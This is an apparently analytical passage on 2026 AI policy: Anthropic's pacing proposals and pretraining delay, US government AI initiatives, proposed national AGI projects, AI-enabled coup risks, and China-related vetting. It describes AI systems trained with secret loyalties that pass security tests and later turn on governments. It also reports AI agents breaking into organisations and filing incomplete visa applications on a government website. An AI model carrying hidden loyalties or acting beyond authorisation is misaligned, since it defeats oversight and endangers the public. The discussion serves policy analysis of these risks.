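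In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion writer in The New Indian Express objects that Amodei wants to slow down and widen the lead at the same time. The writer uses a two-player model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its outcomes depend on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how uncertain the players are that a prize exists. In one outcome, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the writer, making the laggard fear catastrophe more ends Subversion in the model, but taking away its chips does not. The writer therefore argues that Amodei has his priorities reversed, since he spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

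The objection is strong against a long pause but weaker against a short one, because a laggard six months behind gains little chance to overtake if the leader stops for a few weeks. Chip controls can also let the leader pause for longer without being overtaken, even if they don't change the laggard's aims.

Chinese state media paid most attention to the export controls. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (Chen, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI as Cold War*). China Daily saw an attempt to slow China's progress and keep American investors enthusiastic (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). In a letter to The Straits Times, the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci accepted that the controls might be sound but thought it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate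 (*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*). In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how large a lead China would need, in which capabilities, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination.

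### Washington's answer

Amodei's second step depends on the government, because companies may need an exemption from competition law before they can agree to slow down together. Trump dismissed the idea the day after the essay appeared. Chen quotes him as saying that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers, and reports that he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. The New Indian Express reports that within three days of the essay he had also called fear of AI a "hoax". The same article quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Leavy (2026) sided with the president in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

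Premise 5 assumes that a government can give up some of its lead for safety. Trump treated the lead as an achievement to protect, and therefore as a reason to keep going. Advocates can answer that he does not believe in the danger, so he has not had to choose between reducing a risk he takes seriously and keeping the lead. That is a reasonable defence of the logic, but it means accepting that having a lead does not make a government willing to use it for safety. The administration did sign a voluntary accord with leading companies later in September, and Amodei credits it with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

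Trump's refusal is more of a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan than for Anthropic's. In 2026, the companies paused on their own authority. A national project would give that decision to the government, which had just declined to slow down. So far the companies have been more cautious than the government, though a president who received secret reports on dangerous tests might judge differently, as might another president.

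### The delay of November

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that he considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the company wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment first, and that no incident prompted the decision.

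A six-week delay is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead. Anthropic appears to have used the time for safety and security work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, was moving more than 100 other employees, and had dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, which offsets some of the delay.

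On paper, this matches premise 5's prediction that a leader will slow down before anything has gone wrong, but it is hard to check. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its standards are met. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The post also says that Anthropic's October prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, with the stated purpose of protecting its weights from theft. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this critic believes that something was postponed. If theft was the main concern, however, the delay protected Anthropic's lead as much as it protected the public.

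WPXI reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a developer that lost six weeks in a year would still make about 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace. Anthropic has reduced its acceleration, but it is still moving faster than it did in 2025.

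Amodei's limit on self-improvement is smaller still. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, and says that Anthropic's own wait could grow over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, The Straits Times, 2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer so inadequate that he was almost speechless. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that Anthropic trains six more generations of its model, Claude, once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.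 By Amodei's own estimate, then, the voluntary wait is far too short, but the proposed law might be enough if companies could not use the waiting time to advance by other means.

Embedded evaluators should make such promises easier to check. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, because they want to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative questions METR's independence because some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky co-founded before he joined Anthropic. METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up is some evidence of independence, because the finding made the call for a slowdown look less convincing.

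### Lead, incidents or public pressure

The US lead may have been large enough to allow caution. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that slowing down need not endanger Western dominance because China is too far behind. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI worried less about China once they had made distillation harder. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei considers the lead large enough for reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz thinks it is larger than Amodei says.

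Yet Anthropic's behaviour did not closely follow the size of the lead. The lead averaged about seven months before the company withdrew its pledge in February, and one comparison put it at six to seven months in the autumn, when the company delayed its training run. The measurements differ, but nothing in them suggests that the company delayed because the lead had grown much larger. The break-ins, faster self-improvement and public alarm all came between the two decisions. A lead of some months may be necessary for a pause, but it was not enough in February.

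Incidents best explain the pauses in August and September, which followed them within weeks. They may also have led to the November delay. Amodei denies a direct connection, but he had written in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

The effect of public pressure is harder to separate from other motives. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a widely shared warning, and members of Congress were calling for new rules. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time and had reasons to look responsible. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) notes that the call to slow down came from the leading company, and The American Conservative argues that costly regulation would protect large companies from new competitors. Investors did not treat the November delay as a loss. Anthropic's shares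 rose 15.9 per cent on the day, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that afternoon. These pressures do not explain why Anthropic held Mythos back from February, before the public alarm of the autumn. The most likely reason is the model's hacking ability.

The record consists of a few decisions that two companies made in a single year, and the decisions influenced one another. It is also one-sided, because companies announce the pauses they make but rarely the ones they consider and reject. These decisions refute the idea that competition makes restraint impossible, but they don't show that a developer would stop for six months during an intelligence explosion with a Chinese rival close behind, because nobody has yet been in that position.

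Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January 2027. An extension would be more informative if OpenAI had started training a stronger model by then, because Anthropic would be risking its lead by waiting.

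## Institutional analysis: what a national project would do to power at home

A national AGI project would give the government both the decision to pause and control of the strongest AI systems in the country. Critics think this would endanger the liberal democracy that the project's advocates want to protect. They accept much of what the advocates say about dictatorship, but apply it to the United States as well as China. If AI lets a regime in Beijing rule without the cooperation of its police and soldiers, it could let a faction in Washington do the same.

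The criticism is about the power a national project would give to whoever runs it. In the *IV. The Project* section of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that the country will need the government "regardless of the Administration", so his plan has to be safe under any president. The criticism applies most to his merged laboratory and to the USCC's programme. Anthropic's plan avoids part of the problem by keeping several companies in the race, but part of it still arises when the armed forces buy what those companies build.

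### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A president can give an illegal order, but other people have to carry it out. *Liberty by Design*, which examines how automation would change government, calls this kind of check an implicit guardrail. Institutions often avoid illegal acts because their employees might refuse, and that protection disappears when machines do the employees' work.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. In the simplest route they describe, a head of state or military commander openly replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader, and then no longer needs anyone's support for a coup.

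Another route is secret loyalty, in which someone who runs an AI project trains its systems to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. Military robots built this way could pass their security tests, then turn on the government after the army deployed them. Because AI would by then do most AI research, one generation of these systems could also build the same loyalty into the next.

Plotters might also keep the best systems for themselves. A few officials with sole access to superhuman hacking, persuasion, strategic planning and weapons design could build up their power until nobody could stop them. They could do this without corrupting the AI, as long as they prevented others from having anything as good.

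Davidson and his co-authors want AI projects to enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Merging the laboratories would make it nearly impossible to use multiple suppliers. It would also weaken the other safeguards, because the officials enforcing the rules would answer to the people the rules were supposed to restrain.

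*AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a coup could happen but offers little evidence of how likely one is. As long as armies and ministries consist mainly of people, a plotter has to persuade many of them. Automation increases the danger, and it could happen without a national project, since armed forces could use AI from private companies. But Aschenbrenner expects the project to remake US forces within years, and thinks their present weapons will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. On his schedule, soldiers who could refuse to join a coup would lose their importance just when one organisation controlled all their replacements.

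### Oversight of a secret project

The Manhattan Project was so secret that even the vice president did not know about it. An AGI project would also have good reasons for secrecy, since Chinese spies would want the model weights. But the measures that keep out spies also keep out reporters, independent scientists and most of Congress.

In 2026, the public learned how AI agents had broken into other organisations because the companies disclosed it and outside evaluators such as METR investigated. In a classified project, a researcher who revealed the same kind of detail could go to prison, and evaluators would need clearance from the government they were checking.

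Secret programmes do have overseers, including congressional committees, inspectors general and a special court for surveillance. That court repeatedly approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, for example, and the intelligence committees knew about it, but most citizens found out only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it. The episode supports Aschenbrenner's confidence in ordinary institutions, which worked well once they had the facts, but it also supports his critics, because secret oversight alone had let the programme run for years.

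Some advocates recognize the problem. Harris and Harris write that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this" and call for robust democratic oversight. But they also want speed, because they believe the race has already begun. Oversight takes time, and if the project's leaders see every week of delay as a gain for China, they will always have a reason to cut oversight short.

### One Western project or several

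Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, compares a merged project with several competing ones. Its main conclusion is that nobody should be confident that merging would be good. Forethought's best guess is that merging would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

Merging Western AI companies into one project would remove competition between them, but perhaps would not do much to slow the rush to build AGI. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger. Competing companies also have some reasons to be careful. They inspect each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

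A merged project could lengthen the US lead over China by pooling Western chips. It could also shorten the lead, because bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the American side, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories, trying harder to steal model weights, or even blockading Taiwan. Forethought also shares Futerman's worry that a government set on beating China would find it hard to pause, even with a longer lead.

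Forethought's best guess is that China would speed up enough to cancel most of the benefit. China's chip shortage makes this less certain, because merging Chinese AI companies would not produce more chips, though it would let one laboratory use chips now divided among dozens of companies.

Forethought is more certain about the effect on power. A single project would have more resources than any one of several projects, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose malpractice. No competitor would force it to sell its best systems, so the rest of society would have weaker AI to defend its interests with. It would also work more closely with the White House, since a president can closely supervise one project but not ten. Its leaders could therefore more easily conceal a loyalty built into its AI, and would meet less resistance if they used it.

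A government could design the project to limit these dangers, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because the people in charge could change them. A company in a competitive market has to sell its products to survive, but a monopoly would open its models only because the rules required it.

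A single project seems at first to be better at protecting model weights and secrets, because it would have fewer systems to defend, more money, and access to the government's best protection. But it would attract earlier and more serious attacks, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to infiltrate. The government could instead protect several companies or require them to protect themselves. Forethought concludes that merging projects would do more to keep dangerous models from weaker thieves than from China, which has great resources and would want the weights even more.

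Forethought lists several ways in which its best guess could be wrong:

- Only a single project may be able to achieve good enough security.
- Regulation may fail to restrain competing companies.
- China may not speed up as much as the United States does.
- Someone may find a robust way to limit the project's power.
- The danger from AI itself may outweigh the danger from concentrated power.

The last of these matters most to people who worry about alignment. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, a lower estimate than many in the field give. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could reasonably accept more political risk to reduce it.

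Having several projects also creates more chances of disaster, which Forethought does not count. If each of four projects independently had a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one did would be about 19 per cent. Real projects use similar methods, so their failures would not be independent, and one hurried state project could be more dangerous than any of the four. The objection still has some force, because one careful project is safer than four equally careful ones. It is weaker for coups, because although more companies means more chief executives who might try to seize power, each would face rivals with comparable AI.

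Some advocates say the debate is pointless because rising costs will leave only one project anyway. Forethought replies that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Competition law also restricts monopolies, and a government can work closely with developers through defence contracts without merging them.

Forethought thinks that whether there is one project or several matters less than how well either arrangement is designed. A state project could be restricted to pretraining models and testing their safety, and required to share models close to its best with private companies. Separate companies might need a central body's approval before training a much stronger model. To limit the leading company, rules could also require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of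 its best one.

### The case for state control

Aschenbrenner fears that the chief executive of an AI laboratory could overthrow the government, partly because AI would have replaced most of the employees whose help the executive would otherwise need. He also says the laboratories have so few internal controls that a member of staff could misuse the systems unnoticed.

Events in 2026 give this complaint some support. Besides the break-ins, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). A company that can't keep its agents off a government website has weak grounds for asking the public to trust it with superintelligence. Shareholders and customers choose its leaders, directly or indirectly,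 and voters can't remove them.

Aschenbrenner also argues by analogy with nuclear weapons. The US military could already seize power if it wanted to, he writes, and nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals. Citizens rely instead on the same constitutional checks that he expects to restrain the project. He considers a government monopoly on the strongest weapons a great achievement of civilisation, because it replaced private wars with courts.

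His own footnote about automated employees weakens this argument. If automating employees makes a chief executive dangerous because none of them can refuse an order, automating officers would make a president dangerous for the same reason. Courts and Congress would remain, but a judge's order depends on officials obeying it. Nuclear weapons can't run a ministry, search every citizen's messages or write propaganda, so a president who controls them still depends on millions of people, while one who controlled superintelligence might not.

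Aschenbrenner hopes that allies would provide an additional check, but the precedent he cites for the alliance, the 1943 Quebec Agreement, is discouraging. Britain and the United States agreed not to use the atomic bomb against others without each other's consent. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about the secret agreement, cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation with Britain. Allies would have a firmer check if they held some of the computing power and working copies of the models, though each additional copy would give spies another opportunity for theft.

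His argument about theft is stronger, because intelligence agencies know more than any company about how foreign services operate. Governments have still lost important secrets. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos, and in 2016 an unknown group began publishing hacking tools that experts traced to the National Security Agency. These failures don't show that companies would do better, but they suggest that a merger would put all the secrets where one successful spy could reach them.

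There are also more options than Aschenbrenner acknowledges. Congress could leave several companies in business, provide government security for each, and give judges and outside inspectors access. He thinks regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, when officials might face life-or-death choices every week. That is a fair reason to prepare emergency powers, but they could have a time limit and don't require a single laboratory. He admits that almost no one has worked out how the checks on his project would function.

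### What the US government has done

None of the government's main AI initiatives since late 2025 is a national AGI project.

| Case | Form | Legal force | Resemblance to a national AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Executive order | Directs federal agencies, within the law and available funds | Partial: state computing, but for science |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Contract dispute, then a federal ban | Affects agencies and contractors; courts can block it | Little in form, though the state demanded control over uses |
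| White House Accord, September 2026 | Joint pledge by companies | None of its own | Slight: the companies stay separate |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Presidential task force | Coordinates and recommends | Slight: an intelligence chief leads it, but it builds no AI |

The Genesis Mission has the most ambitious language. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), says America is in a race for dominance in AI and needs an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It tells the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI agents and robotic laboratories. Scientists would use the platform on at least 20 national challenges in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American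 Science and Innovation* (2025) says the aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research.

The order never mentions AGI. It doesn't merge companies or restrict what they build, and they take part by agreement. The work depends on funding from Congress, nobody can enforce the order in court, and a later president could revoke it. But it does create things that would be useful to an AGI project, including secure computing for large training runs and strict vetting of users. It requires the energy secretary to report every year to the president, but not to Congress or the public.

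The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was a more direct test of who controls AI. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It threatened to label the company a risk to the military supply chain, or to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, pointing out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

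Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon applied the label. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended these measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public position. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

Officials had a democratic argument that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate. The dispute still supports the critics, because a government seeking AI for its security services tried to remove limits on domestic surveillance. It also supports Aschenbrenner, because a court restrained the government within weeks. The court could do so because a separate company had publicly refused and had its own lawyers, and nobody inside a secret national project would have been in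 that position.

However, having several companies gave the public only limited protection. OpenAI announced an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on the day Trump acted against Anthropic. It said its agreement kept similar limits on surveillance and weapons, but competition among suppliers makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses.

By September, Anthropic had signed the White House Accord with five other companies: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves the companies as independent competitors, so it does little to concentrate power in the state. It also does little to answer the complaint that private laboratories are unaccountable, because it sets no penalty for a company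 that breaks its promises.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The name is misleading, because an order of 29 September had told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows (Eastern Eye, *Trump's AI power move*). According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), the Force will not work as a research laboratory. It has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role.

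The Super Intelligence Force is tied to the security services more by its membership than by its powers. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Clayton, who heads the US intelligence community, will lead the Force, and that its members will include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary as members. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

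The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, which includes the FBI and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open AI investigations or bring charges. This could prevent duplicated work, but it also gives senior appointees early knowledge of cases against companies that the White House may want to help or punish.

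Clayton has said that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the Force is considering mandatory reports of AI incidents. But the Force's stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, and Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, promoting nuclear power while regulating its safety, and in 1974 Congress voted to split it up partly for that reason. Mandatory reports would help outsiders judge the companies if Congress and independent experts could read them. If only the executive branch could read them, it would learn more about the companies, but others would find it no easier to monitor the executive branch.

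## Texts, testimony and surveys: the charge of xenophobia

A national AGI project would have to decide whom to trust with its secrets, and many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from China. Some critics accuse advocates of a race with China of xenophobia, or hostility to foreigners. The accusation covers three independent charges: that the proposals use hostile language about China, that they assume without argument that American dominance would be benign, and that their security measures would restrict people because of their origin.

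Each charge needs different evidence. A text is good evidence of what its author will say in public, but poor evidence of how he treats Chinese colleagues. The wording of a rule indicates whom it would burden, regardless of intent. Someone who quits a job can explain why, and a survey can measure how many people feel the same way, but neither can establish why someone else wrote a policy.

### Hostile language

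Aschenbrenner writes most harshly about the CCP in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He describes a regime that still worships perhaps the greatest totalitarian mass murderer in history. He lists the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong, the surveillance of ordinary citizens, and the police who pull in families when a child overseas attends a protest. Most of these victims are Chinese citizens, so the passage is hard to read as hostility to the Chinese people.

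Other passages are less careful. Aschenbrenner switches between "the CCP" and "China", and never says that his target is the party and not the population. The passage that best supports the charge of xenophobia lists weapons that an early superintelligence might develop, including a biological weapon that could attack everyone except Han Chinese. He offers no evidence that anyone in Beijing wants such a weapon, and the example divides friend from enemy by ethnicity.

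*Situational Awareness* soon drew criticism for its tone. *The AI guys meet national security* sums up part of the argument as "the Reds are coming!" Its author also does not want China to rule the world, but finds it strange that someone who expects superintelligence to make the world unrecognisable within years should still fear a rival nation most of all. The author also asks what an AI might do with access to nuclear weapons if developers had trained it to regard China as the enemy.

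The same author expects people who question the project to be accused of treason. Aschenbrenner does not call his critics traitors, but he comes close to calling the AI companies traitors. In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that selling AGI secrets directly to the CCP "would at least be more honest" than their present security. *The AI guys meet national security* still describes him as sincere and conscientious.

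Others complain that Aschenbrenner treats Chinese researchers mainly as thieves of American discoveries. He does call Chinese models "often mere ripoffs" of American open-source releases. But he also thinks Chinese engineers already have the skill to train very large models, and his alarm depends on that belief.

Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic distinguishes the CCP from the Chinese people. In its May 2026 paper, it says that it focuses on the CCP and does not seek "to undermine the interests or ingenuity of the Chinese people", and it credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent. Eight months earlier, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it had used broader language, counting China among "adversarial nations". The later wording is more precise, but a company that employs Chinese researchers has practical reasons to choose such words, so the change is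 weak evidence of its motives.

### Whether American dominance would be benign

A country can have a brutal rival and still misuse its own power. Aschenbrenner trusts the United States more than China because he thinks a free society can correct its mistakes. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a rush to protect the free world might end with "an American AI Leviathan". Aschenbrenner answered that many unfortunate things would happen, but he was not convinced there was another path. He also said that the scientists who regretted speeding up the atomic bomb were wrong, because American leadership had kept nuclear weapons to a few great powers.

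He therefore argues for American leadership as the best option he can see, but he relies on the institutional checks that critics of a national project doubt.

The forum post *China Derangement Syndrome* argues that advocates switch between three fears: that China might overthrow Western governments, that it might grow so rich and admired that other countries copied its system, or that it might merely make its own regime too strong for the West to overthrow. The post finds little evidence for the first. China has one foreign military base, while the United States has more than 700. It spends 1.7 per cent of its GDP on its armed forces, compared with 3.4 per cent in the United States, and has promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

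Commenters noticed that the post did not mention Taiwan. One wrote that a would-be conqueror usually starts with its neighbours, and another listed the wars China has fought on its borders since 1949, in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. A country that cannot send armies across an ocean will also look peaceful whatever its leaders want. The author partly concedes this, noting that a European in 1895 could have dismissed the United States as harmless for the same reason. This objection is the strongest reply to the post, but it applies to any country that suddenly becomes much more powerful, including a United States with superintelligence.

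Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, and a Russian emigrant in the same discussion objected that foreigners deserved the same protection. Several Americans, some of them employees of AI companies, told him he should mind American surveillance less. A large part of the case for American leadership is its constitutional limits, which most of the world's people cannot rely on.

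Some writers who reject the assumption of American virtue make worse arguments. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* suggests that the persecution of minorities matters less in the long run because nearly everyone would be culturally Han Chinese, perhaps after the state had brutally assimilated the minorities. By this reasoning, persecution no longer matters once it has eliminated minority cultures. The paper does accept that such a future looks considerably worse to anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake.

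A reply to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* is more sensible. Its writer thinks both countries are deeply flawed and tends to favour the United States, but first wants to know which country's labs are more likely to build an AI that does what its makers intend.

### Whom the security measures would affect

Harris and Harris, whose company Gladstone AI advises on AI and national security, write most directly about Chinese staff. Their *America's Superintelligence Project* states that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. This rests on the impression of one unnamed senior researcher, who said that well over half of the researchers were foreign-born and that "a pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals, without giving a number for the latter.

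They argue that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, targets people of Chinese ethnicity as a matter of national policy. They admit in a footnote that public sources put more weight on nationality, and that the claim about ethnicity comes from former defence and intelligence officers. According to these officers, the pressure may start with a relative's healthcare or career and escalate to imprisoning family members or making threats on American soil. The targets can include US citizens, particularly those with relatives or money in China.

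A former security executive illustrated the pressure with a story about a power cut at the University of California, Berkeley. Chinese students in a dormitory supposedly panicked because they could not make a compulsory online check-in, and feared that a mother might lose her insulin or a brother his permission to travel. The executive had heard this from colleagues who had spoken to the dormitory's resident assistant. Even if the story is accurate, it contains no evidence that any of the students stole anything.

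Harris and Harris do not recommend banning Chinese nationals. They praise Chinese researchers' contribution and want to expand a programme that lets foreigners work at US national laboratories with limited access to secrets. But they also want investigators to ask where applicants' relatives live and where they have travelled, monitor their communications, and inspect their phones and laptops. Laboratories would be allowed to dismiss people who failed the checks without facing wrongful-termination lawsuits. Harris and Harris expect "constitutional roadblocks", and their discussion of what to do with researchers who don't pass is partly redacted.

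Questions about relatives formally apply to everyone, but a question about family in China would cause trouble almost only for people of Chinese origin. The concern about coercion also makes victims of Beijing's pressure suspects in America, because a researcher counts as a risk if the CCP could hurt someone they love.

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness proposes vetting and monitoring without a nationality test. He thinks thousands of people have access to the most important secrets, but only dozens at each laboratory need to know the details of a given breakthrough. Restricting the harshest checks to those dozens would spare most employees, Chinese or not.

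Anthropic's restrictions depend on who owns a company, not on its employees' nationality. In September 2025, it stopped serving any firm more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or another unsupported region, wherever the firm operates, according to Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic reasoned that laws can force such firms to share data or help intelligence services. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the rule as the first such limit by a US AI company. A Chinese-born engineer at an American firm can still use Anthropic's models under this rule.

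China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens as well as organisations to support intelligence work, so the legal argument could be extended to cast suspicion on every Chinese citizen in an American laboratory. Anthropic has not proposed anything of the kind. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra (2025), told a Senate subcommittee that the United States benefits enormously from foreign talent, "including many Chinese nationals".

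| Measure | What triggers it | Who would bear most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's vetting | Access to the main secrets | All staff with access, especially those with ties abroad |
| Harris and Harris's vetting | Access, along with family, finances and travel | Staff with ties to China, including US citizens |
| Anthropic's ban of 2025 | Majority ownership by companies from unsupported regions | Chinese-owned firms and their employees of any origin |
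| Anthropic's proposals of 2026 | Purchase or remote use of advanced chips, and distillation | Chinese AI companies and their customers |

Anthropic's measures distinguish fairly well between the Chinese people and the companies that the party can command, although ordinary employees and customers still lose access. Harris and Harris's proposed measures do this much less well.

### The evidence of espionage

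The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked at Google. He pasted confidential material about its AI systems into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a private account. Aschenbrenner points out that this simple trick was not detected immediately, and that Ding attracted suspicion partly by starting companies in China. US authorities arrested Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

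Harris and Harris mention two other incidents alongside Ding's. A Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, and state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave access to customers' data. Both attacks came from outside, so vetting staff by origin would not have stopped them. Only Ding's case supports stricter checks on employees, and better monitoring of file transfers might have caught him without looking into his background.

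Broader claims about espionage are plausible but harder to check. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) considers it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are targeting American AI laboratories. Harris and Harris go further and call all the leading laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", citing mainly a former defence official. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who says he assumes that China downloads the laboratories' research every night. Because intelligence agencies keep their best evidence secret, the small number of public cases does not show that theft is rare, and nobody outside government can say how much of it involves Chinese-born staff.

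Companies can also lose secrets without any crime. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone who worked on a paper about Google's Gemini model and offered them senior jobs. An American-born researcher could accept such an offer as easily as a Chinese researcher.

The Manhattan Project is a useful precedent because it depended on foreigners. Leo Szilard, the physicist who campaigned hardest for secrecy about fission, was Hungarian, and Enrico Fermi was legally an enemy alien for much of the year in which his team built the first reactor. A rule against people from enemy countries would have excluded Fermi, but it would not have kept out all the spies at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs was born in Germany, while Theodore Hall and David Greenglass came from New York.

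### Two personal accounts

Advocates of tighter security complain in turn that the fear of seeming racist makes espionage hard to discuss. The complaint rests largely on Aschenbrenner's experience at OpenAI. In the interview with Patel, he said that he wrote a memo in 2023 criticising the company's defences against foreign theft, and shared it with board members after a serious security incident. By his account, someone from human resources then told him that worrying about CCP espionage was racist and unconstructive, and the company gave him a formal warning.

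OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. Press reports said the company had accused him of leaking information, while he believes the memo was a major reason. The company denied that his security concerns led to his departure. His account of the conversation with human resources is the recollection of one person in dispute with his former employer. If it is accurate, it shows that one employee answered a legitimate warning with a charge of racism. It cannot show how common this was at OpenAI or elsewhere, or whether the memo's language gave the employee any reason for the remark.

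Yao Shunyu, a physicist who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on its Claude models, resigned on 19 September 2025, about two weeks after the company announced its ban on Chinese-owned firms. (Another researcher of the same name left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent.) In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributes about 40 per cent of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", particularly the description of China as an adversarial nation. He says the other 60 per cent involves internal information that he can't disclose.

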